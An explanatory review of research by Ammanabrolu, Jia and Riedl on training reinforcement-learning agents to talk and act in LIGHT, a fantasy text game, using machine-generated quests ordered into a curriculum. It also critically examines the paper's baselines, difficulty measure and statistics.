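# Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl on training agents to speak and act in generated text worlds

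## What it means for an agent to speak and act towards a goal

In a text game, the player reads a description of a place, types a command such as "get sword", and reads what happened. Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl (2022), in *Situated Dialogue Learning through Procedural Environment Generation*, trained software agents to pursue goals in LIGHT, a fantasy text game, by typing commands and talking to another character. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which behavior that earns reward becomes more likely. They practiced on machine-written quests that gradually shifted towards the kinds people had seldom written. This helped on quests the agents had never seen, where the stronger of two versions reached both of its goals 37% of the time, compared with 30% for the same agent trained only on human-written quests.

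Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, Renee Jia and Mark Riedl did the work at Georgia Tech, and Ammanabrolu also had a post at the Allen Institute for AI. Ammanabrolu has since started a lab on language agents in California (UC San Diego, *AI Researcher Raj Ammanabrolu Joins CSE*, 2024), and Riedl directs Georgia Tech's Machine Learning Center (Georgia Tech, *Mark Riedl*). Most of the method dates from 2021, when Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues collected the human-written quests and designed the agent for *How to Motivate Your Dragon*. The 2022 paper changed little besides the supply of quests and a detail of the reward for speech.

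### The game and its quests

LIGHT began at Facebook AI Research. In *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game*, Urbanek, Fan and colleagues (2019) hypothesized that an agent with a world around it would learn to use language more easily than one that sees only text. Crowdworkers wrote almost the whole world, which has 663 locations, 3,462 objects and 1,775 characters. (The 2021 and 2022 papers give 1,775 characters, but the 2019 paper and the project's web page, ParlAI's *LIGHT*, give 1,755.) Each character has a persona of a few first-person sentences about who they are, and each object has properties that determine whether a character can pick it up, wear it or eat it.

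A graph of places, people and things underlies the text. "Put robes in closet" changes that graph, and works only if the character is holding the robes. Characters can also emote with 22 gestures, such as winking or sulking, which don't change the graph. Urbanek and colleagues recorded 10,777 episodes of crowdworkers playing in pairs, but gave the players no goals, so the recordings contain a lot of small talk and few attempts to get something done.

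The 2021 dataset, LIGHT-Quests, filled that gap. A crowdworker saw a character, a setting and one command, and had to explain why the character would carry out that command now. Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues use the example throughout of a dragon on a cliff edge, facing a knight, with the command "hit knight". The worker gave the dragon a short-term motivation (recover the stolen egg and punish the knight), a longer-term one (return the egg to the hoard) and a lifelong one (own the largest hoard any dragon ever had). The worker also filled in a timeline with three actions before the present one and three after, including taking back the golden egg ten minutes before and eating the knight fifteen minutes after.

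For the agents, a quest consists of a short motivation and the goal action that completes it. The two may match only loosely. The dragon's motivation mentions an egg and a punishment, but the goal action covers only the punishment, so a dragon that persuaded the knight to return the egg and then flew home would fail the quest.

There are 5,982 such quests for training, with smaller sets for validation and testing. People played some of them with a computer-controlled partner, which produced 2,111 demonstrations, 211 of them reserved for testing. In one, the person playing the dragon threatens the knight, offers him ten seconds to tell an amusing story, and seizes the egg. The knight protests that a polite request would have been enough, but the dragon makes more threats and then strikes the knight. This proportion of talk to action is typical, as the average demonstration has 10.74 utterances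 and 2.18 actions.

### One turn of the agent

The agent starts each turn with a single text containing the setting, its persona, its motivation, and everything either character has said or done so far. It never sees the underlying graph, so the game is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent must make good decisions with incomplete information.

An encoder, which is a transformer network like those behind today's language models, turns the text into numbers for the rest of the system. Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl compared two encoders. The scratch encoder has three layers and no prior training. The adaptive encoder has twelve layers and 256 million parameters, pre-trained on Reddit conversations, commonsense facts and LIGHT itself. Reinforcement learning leaves those parameters fixed and trains only three new layers on top of them.

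A switch then determines whether the agent acts or speaks. It follows a schedule that allows one action after a set number of utterances, so the agent doesn't judge for itself whether to ask for the sword or grab it. The ratio comes from the human demonstration of the same quest during training, and from the average over human demonstrations at test time. When Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues replaced this schedule with a rigid rule of one action every three steps, the adaptive agent's success at completing goal actions fell from 42% to 27%.

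Depending on the switch, one of two policy networks chooses what the agent does or says. The action network picks from 4,710 commands and the dialogue network from 22,672 utterances, both lists taken from the human demonstrations. The agent can't compose new lines, so it can't ask for an object that nobody asked for in the demonstrations. This restriction let the researchers filter out offensive lines in advance, and it keeps the agent's sentences grammatical even if training goes wrong. It also makes the test a little easier, because the lists draw on all 2,111 demonstrations, including the 211 used for testing. On an unfamiliar quest, the agent's options therefore include the lines from the human playthrough, although they aren't marked as such.

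The partner then responds with words or an action. It is a separate model, trained on Reddit and on human play in LIGHT, and has no motivation of its own. Finally, the game engine updates the world and checks whether anyone has completed the goal action.

### Why the partner stays frozen

The partner stays fixed while the agent learns, because models that learn together tend to abandon ordinary language for whatever code earns reward, which is called language drift.

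Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured the effect with two translation models. One translated French into English, the other translated that English into German, and the reward depended only on the German. Both models had already been trained on real translation. Joint training raised the German's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 16.30 to 24.51, but lowered the English's score from 27.18 to 12.38. Much of the gain in German did not depend on the drift, since the score still reached 22.37 when the first model was fixed and only the second learned.

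In LIGHT the fixed list already rules out gibberish, but it can't stop phrases from taking on new meanings. Two agents that learned together could settle on "Good day" as the signal for handing over a sword. A frozen partner keeps reacting to words as it learned to from human text, and the agent has to adapt to those reactions. *I love your chain mail!* (Prabhumoye, Li and colleagues, 2020) used the same safeguard in an earlier LIGHT experiment, where the agent could only talk and had one or three turns to get a fixed partner to perform a named action, such as putting on chain mail. A frozen partner also keeps its quirks, which an agent can find and use, and some of the successful persuasion in the 2021 transcripts looks more like a lucky trigger than an argument. In one transcript, a king's adviser who needs to fetch the king's pet remarks that the wizard is not the lion, and the wizard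 hands over a "large perlion".

### How reward changes behavior

The training algorithm is A2C, short for advantage actor-critic. The actors are the two policy networks, which make the choices. The critic is a third network, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its present situation onwards. After each step the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic expected:

advantage = *r* + γ*V*(next situation) − *V*(present situation)

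Here *r* is the reward just received, *V* is the critic's estimate, and γ, set at 0.99, makes later reward count slightly less. A positive advantage makes the agent more likely to repeat the choice, and a negative one less likely.

Suppose the critic values the current situation at 0.3 (the numbers here are invented). The agent asks for the sword, the partner hands it over, and the quest ends with a reward of 1. The advantage is 0.7, so the agent becomes more likely to make that request in similar situations. If the agent had instead made small talk that led to a situation worth only 0.2, the advantage would have been about −0.1.

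Both policies share one critic because the agent can earn the reward for the goal action by speaking, if its words move the partner to carry out that action. Acting never earns the agent the speech reward. Two further training terms help the agent search. One keeps its choices varied, and the other pushes the networks towards commands that are possible at that moment and lines that fit the conversation. In preliminary experiments, Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues found that this second term cut the training needed by a couple of orders of magnitude.

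### Act goals and speech goals

An *act goal* is to bring about the quest's goal action. The reward is 1 on completion and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the agent does it. If the motivation is to acquire a sword, the agent may pick one up, steal one, or talk the partner into dropping one and then take it. These are all self act completions. If the partner gives the agent the sword because of something the agent said, that is a partner act completion, and the reward is the same.

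A *speech goal* is to produce utterances that sound natural for the character and the motivation. The Dungeon Master, a model trained on human quest demonstrations and the original LIGHT conversations to rank how well an utterance fits its context, evaluates whether the agent succeeds. Earlier, during data collection, the same model scored human players on their role-play and unlocked actions once they had earned enough points.

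Let *L* be the number of utterances in the human demonstration of a quest. The agent earns:

- 1/(2*L*) for an utterance that appears in the demonstration, at most once per episode for each such utterance;
- a further 1/(2*L*) each time the Dungeon Master ranks the agent's utterance among its top *k* candidates.

If a demonstration has ten utterances, each part of the speech reward is worth 0.05, so a line that satisfies both parts receives a tenth of the reward for the goal action. Speech rewards are smaller and more frequent than act rewards.

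The machine-written quests of 2022 have no demonstrations, so only the Dungeon Master's part remains. Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl do not say what *L* stands for in that case. Neither paper gives the score at which a speech goal counts as reached, so "33% of speech goals" is useful for comparing agents but hard to interpret by itself. The measure is also somewhat circular, because the model that defines success at natural speech also supplied the reward for it in training.

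Persuasion belongs under act goals, though the names may suggest otherwise. In the 2021 transcripts, a witch in a prison tower needs a dirty wooden bucket for a potion. She tells the fairy beside her to "give me that bucket or I'll feed you to my cat", and the fairy gives it to her. The witch has reached her *act* goal entirely by talking. Her speech goal depends on whether her lines sounded like a witch who wants a bucket, regardless of whether the fairy agrees, so an agent can miss its speech goal with a blunt demand that works.

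### Agents that can only talk

To test how much speech contributes, Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues trained some agents only to act and others only to speak. They trained another group to speak without a speech reward, so these agents were rewarded only if they got their partner to complete the quest. The figures below are percentages of goals reached on the test quests.

| What the agent could do | Act goals, scratch | Speech goals, scratch | Act goals, adaptive | Speech goals, adaptive |
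|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act and speak | 41.8 | 11.8 | 42.0 | 33.0 |
| Act only | 47.8 | – | 46.9 | – |
| Speak only | 3.6 | 16.5 | 4.0 | 34.1 |
| Speak only, no speech reward | 5.3 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 9.5 |

Agents that could only speak completed about 4% of act goals, while human players, who could both speak and act, completed 60% during data collection. Agents that could only act did better at act goals than agents that could do both, so conversation, on balance, made agents worse at completing quests. The agent with both abilities seems to complete its quests mostly through its own actions and to talk in character along the way.

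Removing the speech reward raised the adaptive agent's persuasion from 4.0% to 6.7% and cut its speech goals from 34.1% to 9.5%. Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues infer that the lines that persuade a partner are often at odds with the lines that sound natural. They may well be right, but the gain amounts to only about six quests out of 211. It could also have another cause. The agent gets the speech reward for almost every good line and the persuasion reward hardly ever, so when both are available it may learn to earn the easier one, even if the two kinds of line don't conflict much.

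The 4% also partly reflects the quests themselves. A fairy can hand over a bucket, but nothing the dragon says will get the knight to strike the dragon's blow for it. Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues do not report how many of the test quests a partner could have completed for the agent, so the figure does not separate weak persuasion from quests in which persuasion could not help.

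## How the worlds and quests are generated and ordered

Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues paid crowdworkers $2.75 for each quest, which took about ten minutes to write. For the 2022 experiments, Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl had a chain of trained models write more quests and build a small world around each. This is procedural generation, which means creating levels or environments by algorithm instead of by hand (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*). Many generators follow rules that a designer wrote, but the models for LIGHT learned from the crowdworkers' data which people, places and things belong together.

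### From a gravedigger to a finished world

To generate a quest, the program first picks a lead character at random, with every character in the training quests equally likely. Suppose it picks a gravedigger, who comes with a name and a persona.

The next step chooses the gravedigger's starting location with a retrieval model, which scores existing candidates, here the locations that crowdworkers wrote, and returns the best match. The model, StarSpace, turns each text into a list of numbers, ignoring word order, and compares the lists. Each training example pairs a character with the location where a crowdworker put them and with several wrong locations, called negative candidates. Training raises the score of the right pair and lowers the others, until "gravedigger" matches "cemetery" much better than "royal kitchen".

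Two copies of BART, a language model, then write the quest. BART reads its whole input *X* and produces an output *Y* one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so that each token depends on the input and on the tokens before it:

P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*y*₁ | *X*) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *X*) × P(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂, *X*) × …

The first BART model receives the character, a gravedigger, and the location, a cemetery, and writes a short motivation, such as "Your motivation is to borrow the priest's lantern." The second receives the character, location and motivation and writes the goal action, "get lantern". The crowdworkers had worked in the opposite order, from command to motivation.

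The quest now mentions a priest and a lantern, but the cemetery may contain neither. Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl use three more retrieval models to fill such gaps, in a stage they call alignment. Each model is a biencoder, in which one transformer encodes the quest and its surroundings, another encodes a candidate, and the inner product of the two encodings is the candidate's score. The first biencoder adds a second character, ideally the priest. The second adds four neighboring locations, perhaps a chapel, a crypt, a road and a forest, which the gravedigger can reach from the cemetery with commands such as "go west". The third adds objects to the five locations, ideally including a lantern.

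Only the motivation and the goal action are new text. The people, places and objects come from LIGHT, so if BART generates a quest that mentions a bone lantern and LIGHT doesn't contain one, no retrieval model can supply it.

Retrieval also favors typical elements over unusual ones. Fan, Urbanek and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Interactive Worlds with Text*, built larger LIGHT maps with similar models and found the king's quarters in 34% of 5,000 maps, while about a third of the characters never appeared. They suggest that a model will score a plain "priestess" above "an old, wizened priestess" who appears only once in the training data. The random draw avoids this problem for the lead character, but not for the partner, the neighboring locations or the objects.

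### How well the components work

Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl tested each component on LIGHT data that it had not seen in training.

| Component | Method | Hits@10 | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Retrieval | 0.543 | 0.153 | – |
| Object | Retrieval | 0.563 | 0.154 | – |
| Character | Retrieval | 0.653 | 0.289 | – |
| Short motivation | BART | – | 0.488 | 7.55 |
| Goal action | BART | – | 0.763 | 3.75 |

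Hits@10 is the share of cases in which the crowdworker's choice is among the model's ten best candidates. Candidates that leave out that choice can still be plausible. For example, a cemetery might hold a lantern even if the crowdworker only thought of a shovel. In a comparison run by Fan and colleagues, people preferred StarSpace's routes through LIGHT to routes built from the crowdworkers' own pairings of locations more than 60% of the time.

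For the two BART models, F1 measures how many words the output shares with the human version. If the human wrote "get lantern" and the model writes "get candle", half the words match and F1 is about 0.5, even though the quest is different. The F1 of 0.763 for goal actions therefore doesn't mean that 76% of them are right. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about the human text. A perplexity of 3.75 means that its uncertainty about each token is about the same as if it were choosing among 3.75 equally likely ones.

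Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl think characters are easier to retrieve because motivations often name them but leave objects implicit. Their example is a knight who must equip a sword before hitting a dragon. The general point is plausible, but the example is poor, because the LIGHT rules listed by Prabhumoye and colleagues only require a character to be in the same room as someone to hit them. Ammanabrolu and colleagues also compare writing a goal action to summarizing, since the action is mostly a shorter version of the motivation. The way the data was collected probably helps too, since a crowdworker who has to explain "get shovel" will usually mention a shovel.

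Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl chose StarSpace because of the results of Fan and colleagues, where it ranked the right neighboring location first 45.5% of the time, against 30.2% for a biencoder. StarSpace also did better on objects in that comparison, by 47.3% to 34.0%, so it is a little puzzling that the 2022 pipeline retrieves objects with a biencoder. In their paper's text, StarSpace chooses the first location, but the table of scores lists it under characters, so it is unclear which step the score of 0.653 describes.

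### Quests that can be completed

A quest is achievable if someone can carry out its goal action in the generated world. Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl report that 89% of the generated environments contain achievable quests. In the other 11%, an agent can still earn reward for speaking in character, but it cannot earn the reward for the goal action.

They don't explain how they arrived at 0.89, but an appendix describes a related check. A program extracts the noun from the motivation or the goal action and checks whether it appears among the objects and characters in the same world. It found the noun for 91–93% of motivations and 93–94% of goal actions. In the worlds assembled entirely at random, which the experiments use for comparison, the noun from the motivation was present at most 30% of the time.

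A character may be unable to complete a quest even when the noun is present, because LIGHT's commands have other conditions. "Get lantern" requires a lantern with the property "gettable", so a lantern that a crowdworker described as bolted to the chapel wall would pass the check, but the gravedigger couldn't take it. "Steal lantern from priest" works only if the priest is holding the lantern. "Wear", "eat" and "drink" each require the character to be carrying an object of the right kind.

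The check can also fail a quest that is possible. If the gravedigger's motivation is to find a snack and the goal action is "eat apple", the quest requires an apple but no object called "snack". Neither figure measures whether the goal action makes sense for the motivation. If the gravedigger wants a lantern and the goal action is "hug priest", the agent can complete the quest but learns little about pursuing a motivation.

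### Why rare quests count as hard

The generated quests are meant to correct an imbalance in LIGHT, where most human-written quests are about getting an object, or hitting or hugging someone. Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl argue that an agent trained on the human-written quests sees enough variety in the common types to generalize, but can complete the few rare ones by memorizing the exact sequence of actions and lines of dialogue. That sequence is useless in a new quest, so they expect rare types to be harder and measure difficulty by rarity.

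As preliminary evidence, Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl cite a positive correlation between the number of training examples of a quest type and success at test time in a 2020 experiment by Prabhumoye and colleagues. Prabhumoye and colleagues did not calculate a correlation. They published the success rate for each action that an agent had to persuade its partner to take, and how many of the 1,000 test episodes had that action as the goal. The table below gives the results for an agent that had three turns and chose a conversation topic each turn.

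| Action | Test episodes | Success | What the partner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | 222 | 85% | Someone in the room |
| Get | 213 | 44% | An object it can pick up |
| Hit | 172 | 64% | Someone in the room |
| Give | 136 | 57% | To hold the object |
| Remove | 127 | 28% | To wear or wield the object |
| Steal | 55 | 80% | Someone else who holds the object |
| Drop | 27 | 7% | To carry the object |
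| Put | 25 | 4% | To carry the object, and a place for it |
| Eat | 10 | 60% | To carry food |
| Wear | 10 | 20% | To carry something wearable |
| Drink | 3 | 33% | To carry a drink |

More common actions tended to succeed more often, but there are large exceptions. For example, "steal" is much rarer than "remove" but succeeded almost three times as often. The rank correlation for this agent is about 0.5, where 1 would mean that more common actions always succeeded more and 0 would mean no relation. For a second agent, which chose among likely lines instead of topics, it is about 0.7. Prabhumoye and colleagues ran the same test with LIGHT's gestures, where the correlation is about 0.7 for the first agent but only 0.1 for the second. If rarity alone made a goal hard, it should have done so for both agents.

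These are also counts of test episodes. They probably resemble the training counts, since both come from the same recorded games, but this is an assumption. A more serious problem is that frequency and success may share a cause. A character can hug or hit anyone in the room at any time, but needs the right object in hand to drop or wear something. Such conditions would make an action both rarer in human play and harder to bring about through talk. If so, a thousand more "put" quests would not make "put" as easy as "hug". Prabhumoye and colleagues attribute the differences partly to how distinctive an action is, and consider "get", "give" and "drop" easy to confuse.

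Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl sort quests by verb because, they argue, verbs trigger the game's subroutines. But they count the first verb of the *motivation*, while the game executes the verb of the *goal action*. The gravedigger's quest, for example, counts as a "borrow" quest, although LIGHT has no such command and the agent only has to get a lantern. LIGHT has 13 action verbs, while the paper charts the 20 most common verbs in motivations, so some of the "rare types" are probably common actions described in unusual words. Practice with them could still help an agent understand more ways of stating a goal, but that is a different benefit from learning new kinds of action.

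### Other measures of difficulty

Most reinforcement learning curricula, which order training tasks from easier to harder, measure difficulty by how the agent performs. The 2021 LIGHT agent did this in a simple way, practicing more often on quests it had completed less often. The training method changed little in 2022, so the agent may still have done this within each pool of quests.

Sampling quests by failure rate favors impossible ones, because the agent always fails them. *No Regrets* (2024) avoids this by preferring tasks with high "learnability", *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. Learnability is 0 for tasks the agent always or never solves, and peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds in half of its attempts.

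Another approach is to train an adversary to design the tasks. If the adversary's only aim is for the agent to fail, it soon learns to build mazes with no way to the goal. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, therefore added a second agent that works with the adversary, and rewarded the adversary for regret:

regret = second agent's reward − learning agent's reward

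In an impossible maze both agents get no reward, so regret is zero. If the second agent averages a reward of 0.8 and the learner averages 0.3, regret is 0.5. The adversary therefore looks for solvable tasks that the learner can't do yet, and has to find new ones as the learner improves.

Rarity can differ widely from these measures, as two invented quests show. In the first, a sailor already holding a mug of ale wants to drink it. Rarity rates this quest as hard because hardly any quests are about drinking, but it takes only one command. In the second, a thief wants to get a crown that is in one of four neighboring rooms. This quest counts as easy because "get" is among the most common types. But the thief may have to enter three wrong rooms and come back each time, then enter the right room and pick up the crown, for a total of eight commands. At the usual rate of about five utterances per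 action, the thief would also have to produce about forty utterances. An agent's success rate would show the difference between these quests within a few attempts.

Rarity could make even a short quest hard, because an agent that has rarely seen the word "drink" has little basis for picking "drink ale" from its long list of commands. This seems right for the scratch encoder, but less so for the adaptive one, whose pre-training probably covered what people do with ale.

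The practical case for rarity is better. A program can count verbs before training, without running any agent, and Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl doubted that methods which search for suitable goals would scale to goals written in natural language. Later results give some support to this doubt. In *Syllabus*, Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024) tested several popular automatic curricula on two very complex games, NetHack and Neural MMO, and found that they worked much less well than in the games they were developed for. Success rates have nonetheless become a common guide in training language models, because the learning signal is strongest at intermediate rates, as *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) notes. Coverage also still matters. *GRADUS* (2026) generates tasks for language-model agents partly by looking for combinations of outcomes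 that its collection lacks.

### Flattening the pool

To make rare types more common, Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl run the pipeline repeatedly until the most common type has at most *n* more quests than the rarest. A smaller *n* spreads the quests more evenly across types, which makes the pool harder by their measure.

Take a toy pool with 100 "get" quests, 60 "hit" quests and 10 "hug" quests. If "get" stays at 100, the rarest type must reach 36 for *n* = 64, 84 for *n* = 16 and 98 for *n* = 2. That would take at least 26, 98 and 126 new quests respectively, because "hit" also has to grow for the two flatter pools. The flatter pools would then also be the larger ones, and an agent might do better on them simply because it had more material. Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl therefore keep the number of generated quests the same in every pool and change only the mix. With 126 generated quests each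 time, the toy pools could look like this:

| Pool | Get | Hit | Hug | Total | Share of "hug" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human quests | 100 | 60 | 10 | 170 | 6% |
| *n* = 64 | 128 | 104 | 64 | 296 | 22% |
| *n* = 16 | 106 | 100 | 90 | 296 | 30% |
| *n* = 2 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 296 | 33% |

In this example, most of the change comes with the first step, and the last two pools are almost the same. How closely the real pools follow this pattern depends on their size. If the most common type had 1,000 quests, the rarest would still have 936 at *n* = 64, and all three generated pools would be nearly flat. The paper charts only normalized counts, so *n* indicates the order of the pools more reliably than how much they differ.

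Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl don't explain how the pipeline produces the missing types. BART was trained on the imbalanced human quests, and nothing in its input specifies a verb, so the simplest method would be to generate many quests and discard the surplus. If BART generated "hug" motivations as often as they occur in the toy pool, it would need about 1,500 attempts to produce the 88 that *n* = 2 requires.

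Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl add that flattening the verbs also evens out the nouns in the motivations, and they describe this as greater diversity. The flatter pools do distribute their vocabulary more evenly but, judging by their word counts, it isn't larger. Between the unflattened generated pool and *n* = 2, the number of different words in the motivations fell slightly, from 448 to 436, and the number of different two-word sequences in the goal actions fell from 5,148 to 4,594.

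### The training schedule

The agent trains on four pools in order: the human quests, then *n* = 64, *n* = 16 and *n* = 2. Sixteen copies of the agent play in parallel, and each spends 2.5 million interactions on each pool, or 10 million in total. Agents that train on only one pool also get 10 million interactions per copy, so the curriculum doesn't give the agent more practice.

The agent moves on from each pool after 2.5 million interactions, even if it still fails most of it. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) contrasts predefined stages like these, typical of early curricula, with newer methods that re-estimate difficulty as the model learns.

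Besides changing the balance of verbs, the first change of pool introduces machine-written quests from *n* = 64 onwards. The agent can't complete some of these quests, and none of them offers the part of the speech reward that depends on human demonstrations. Any of these changes could explain a difference between an agent trained only on human quests and one trained on the whole sequence, so the experiments also need agents trained on each generated pool separately.

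## Whether the curriculum made agents generalize

Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl trained agents on each generated pool separately. They found that agents trained on the whole sequence of generated quests performed better than agents trained on the human quests alone. The evidence that the improvement came from moving from common to rare quest types is much weaker.

### The test and the scores

Every agent attempted each of 211 human-written test quests once, without further training (zero-shot evaluation). The quest generators had been trained only on the training data, which excluded these quests. Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl ran each experiment with three random seeds and averaged the results.

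They compared four ways of training an agent. With no curriculum, the agent practiced on the human-written quests. With oversampling, it practiced on the same quests but saw the rare types more often, which balanced the verbs without adding new material. The other two methods used machine-written quests. For random worlds, the program picked characters, locations and objects at random, and BART then wrote quests to fit them. For generated worlds, the program ran the full pipeline. The table gives the percentage of test quests on which agents reached each goal, and both goals in the same episode, after training on the full sequence of pools.

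| Training | Act, adaptive | Speech, adaptive | Both, adaptive | Act, scratch | Speech, scratch | Both, scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 42.0 | 33.0 | 30.3 | 41.8 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| Oversampled rare quests | 47.3 | 35.8 | 34.4 | 46.0 | 14.5 | 13.8 |
| Random worlds | 33.5 | 22.1 | 20.7 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Generated worlds | 50.6 | 38.2 | 37.3 | 47.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 |

With a curriculum of generated worlds, the adaptive agent reached both goals on about 79 of the 211 quests, compared with 64 without a curriculum. The scratch agent improved from about 22 to 33 quests.

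The combined score mostly follows the speech score, because agents that reached their speech goal nearly always completed the quest too. The scratch agent trained on generated worlds completed almost as many quests as the adaptive one, but it missed the speech goal on two thirds of the quests it completed. Pre-training therefore helped mainly with talking in character.

The adaptive agent achieved 50.6% on act goals and human players achieved 60% in 2021, but the conditions differed too much for the gap to be a good estimate of how far the agents were from human skill. Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues recorded the human figure while collecting data, not in a test on these 211 quests. People had at most six turns of dialogue and had to earn a role-play score before they could act. The agents needed no such score, and their training settings list 100 steps per episode. On the other hand,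 people could type whatever they liked.

A more useful comparison is with the 2021 agents that could act but not speak, which completed 47–48% of quests. The curriculum brought the scratch agent to about that level, and only the adaptive agent clearly exceeded it.

### The baseline probably dates from 2021

All six scores in the "no curriculum" row match the 2021 scores to the last digit. Three new training runs per encoder would be very unlikely to reproduce all six averages exactly, so Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl probably reused the earlier results.

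That matters because the amount of training differed. In 2021, Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues ran 32 copies of the agent for 1 million interactions each, or 32 million in total. The 2022 agents were trained with 16 copies for 10 million interactions each, or 160 million in total. If the baseline is the 2021 agent, the curriculum agents had five times as many interactions.

Extra practice alone probably doesn't explain the gain, though. The agents trained on a single oversampled pool also had 160 million interactions, all on human quests. On the pool with *n* = 64, the adaptive agent reached both goals 31.2% of the time and the scratch agent 9.7%, against baselines of 30.3% and 10.3%. These agents, the study's closest equivalent to a baseline with the full budget, did about as well as the original baselines.

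Even the "no curriculum" baseline already favored quests that the agent had often failed, as the 2021 training did, so the 2022 curriculum had to improve on that.

### How large a difference has to be

Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl state that all pairwise comparisons between their scores are statistically significant, but they don't name a test. This can't be true of every pair, because scratch agents trained only on the generated pools with *n* = 16 and *n* = 2 both scored 11.2%, and two of the random-world agents both scored 0.9%. The statement also conflicts with the main text, which reports "no significant gains" from the flattened pools on their own.

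A rough calculation shows which differences deserve confidence. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 2 percentage points. If it was 2 points for both agents in a comparison, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

√(2² / 3 + 2² / 3) ≈ 1.6 points

With only three runs per agent and a standard deviation of 2 points, a standard two-sided *t*-test at the 5% level requires a difference of about 4.5 points. If the standard deviation was 1 point, 2.3 would be enough. The total gains from the generated curriculum, 7.0 points for the adaptive agent and 5.2 for the scratch agent, exceed 4.5 points, but several of the smaller differences on which the paper bases its explanations do not.

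This calculation covers only random variation between training runs. A different set of 211 quests would also have given different scores, which adds a standard error of about 3.3 points for a success rate of 37%. The agents all faced the same quests, so comparing them quest by quest could remove much of this uncertainty, but the published scores are averages.

### Order

Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl infer that agents need pools of steadily increasing difficulty, and that starting on many rare, generated quests can make them worse. They base this on agents that trained on one pool for the whole budget. The scores below are for both goals together.

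| Encoder and training | Only *n* = 64 | Only *n* = 16 | Only *n* = 2 | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, oversampled | 31.2 | 31.7 | 32.1 | 34.4 |
| Adaptive, random worlds | 9.2 | 11.6 | 15.3 | 20.7 |
| Adaptive, generated worlds | 33.0 | 35.9 | 35.7 | 37.3 |
| Scratch, oversampled | 9.7 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 13.8 |
| Scratch, random worlds | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Scratch, generated worlds | 10.7 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 15.5 |

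The sequence beats the best single pool in all six rows, so it probably helps somewhat, but how much depends on the encoder. With generated worlds, the adaptive agent already reached 35.9% on one pool, and the sequence added 1.4 points, or about three quests, which is well within the range of chance. For the scratch agent, the sequence added 4.3 points, or nine quests, which is most of its total gain. This may be because the scratch agent has to learn to read while it learns to play, and common quests are easier to start with.

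The warning about starting on hard quests has little support. Every agent trained on a single generated pool did at least slightly better than the baseline on act goals, speech goals and both together. Outside the random worlds, the losses came from the scratch agent on oversampled human quests, and they were largest at *n* = 64, the least flat of the three pools. If training on rare quests early were harmful, the *n* = 2 pool should have produced the worst results, but it produced the best of the three.

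Even the scratch agent's 4.3 points may not come from the order. An agent that goes through the sequence trains on four pools instead of one, and spends a quarter of its time on the human quests, which most resemble the test and offer the full speech reward. To isolate the effect of order, one would train an agent on the same four pools shuffled together and another on the pools in reverse, but Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl did neither. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) identifies a similar problem in more recent work on language models, where many curricula change the sampling or the reward along with the order.

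Studies that did run such controls give mixed results. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) compared thousands of orderings on standard benchmark datasets. Runs in which the training set grew over time but the examples came in random order did as well as or better than runs that went from easy to hard, so any benefit seemed to come from the growing training set rather than the order. Easy-to-hard order did help when training time was short or the data was noisy. The noisy-data exception could apply to LIGHT, where about a ninth of the generated worlds contain no achievable quest.

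*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) compared easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy, mixed and random orders of training problems for language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues held the number of training updates fixed and tested the models on arithmetic and logic problems harder than those in training. No order was consistently better, whether the models were trained by reinforcement learning or on worked solutions. On arithmetic problems with at least 11 steps, for example, reinforcement learning raised the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 3% to 27% with random order and to 28% with easy-to-hard order.

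These models had extensive pre-training, so they resemble the adaptive agent more than the scratch agent, and the small effect of order matches the adaptive agent's 1.4 points. But the problems were synthetic, with clearly defined difficulty, and Mordig and colleagues note that order could still affect how fast a model learns. *Ladders of Thought* (2026), by contrast, reports that easy-to-hard order beat random order on reasoning problems and that hard-to-easy order did worst. The best results came from a curriculum that adapted to the model during training, whereas LIGHT's schedule was fixed.

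### New quests and repeated ones

Oversampling, which adds no new quests, produced 4.1 points of the adaptive agent's 7.0-point improvement and 3.5 points of the scratch agent's 5.2-point improvement. The generation pipeline, which is most of the paper's technical work, accounts for the remaining 2.9 and 1.7 points, or about six and four quests, respectively.

Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl attribute this remainder to variety within each quest type, which makes memorizing harder. This explanation is reasonable, and the adaptive agent's results on the single pools support it. Its best score was 35.9% on generated quests and 32.1% on repeated ones. The scratch agent's best scores were 11.2% and 11.1%, so new quests made a visible difference to it only when they came in a sequence.

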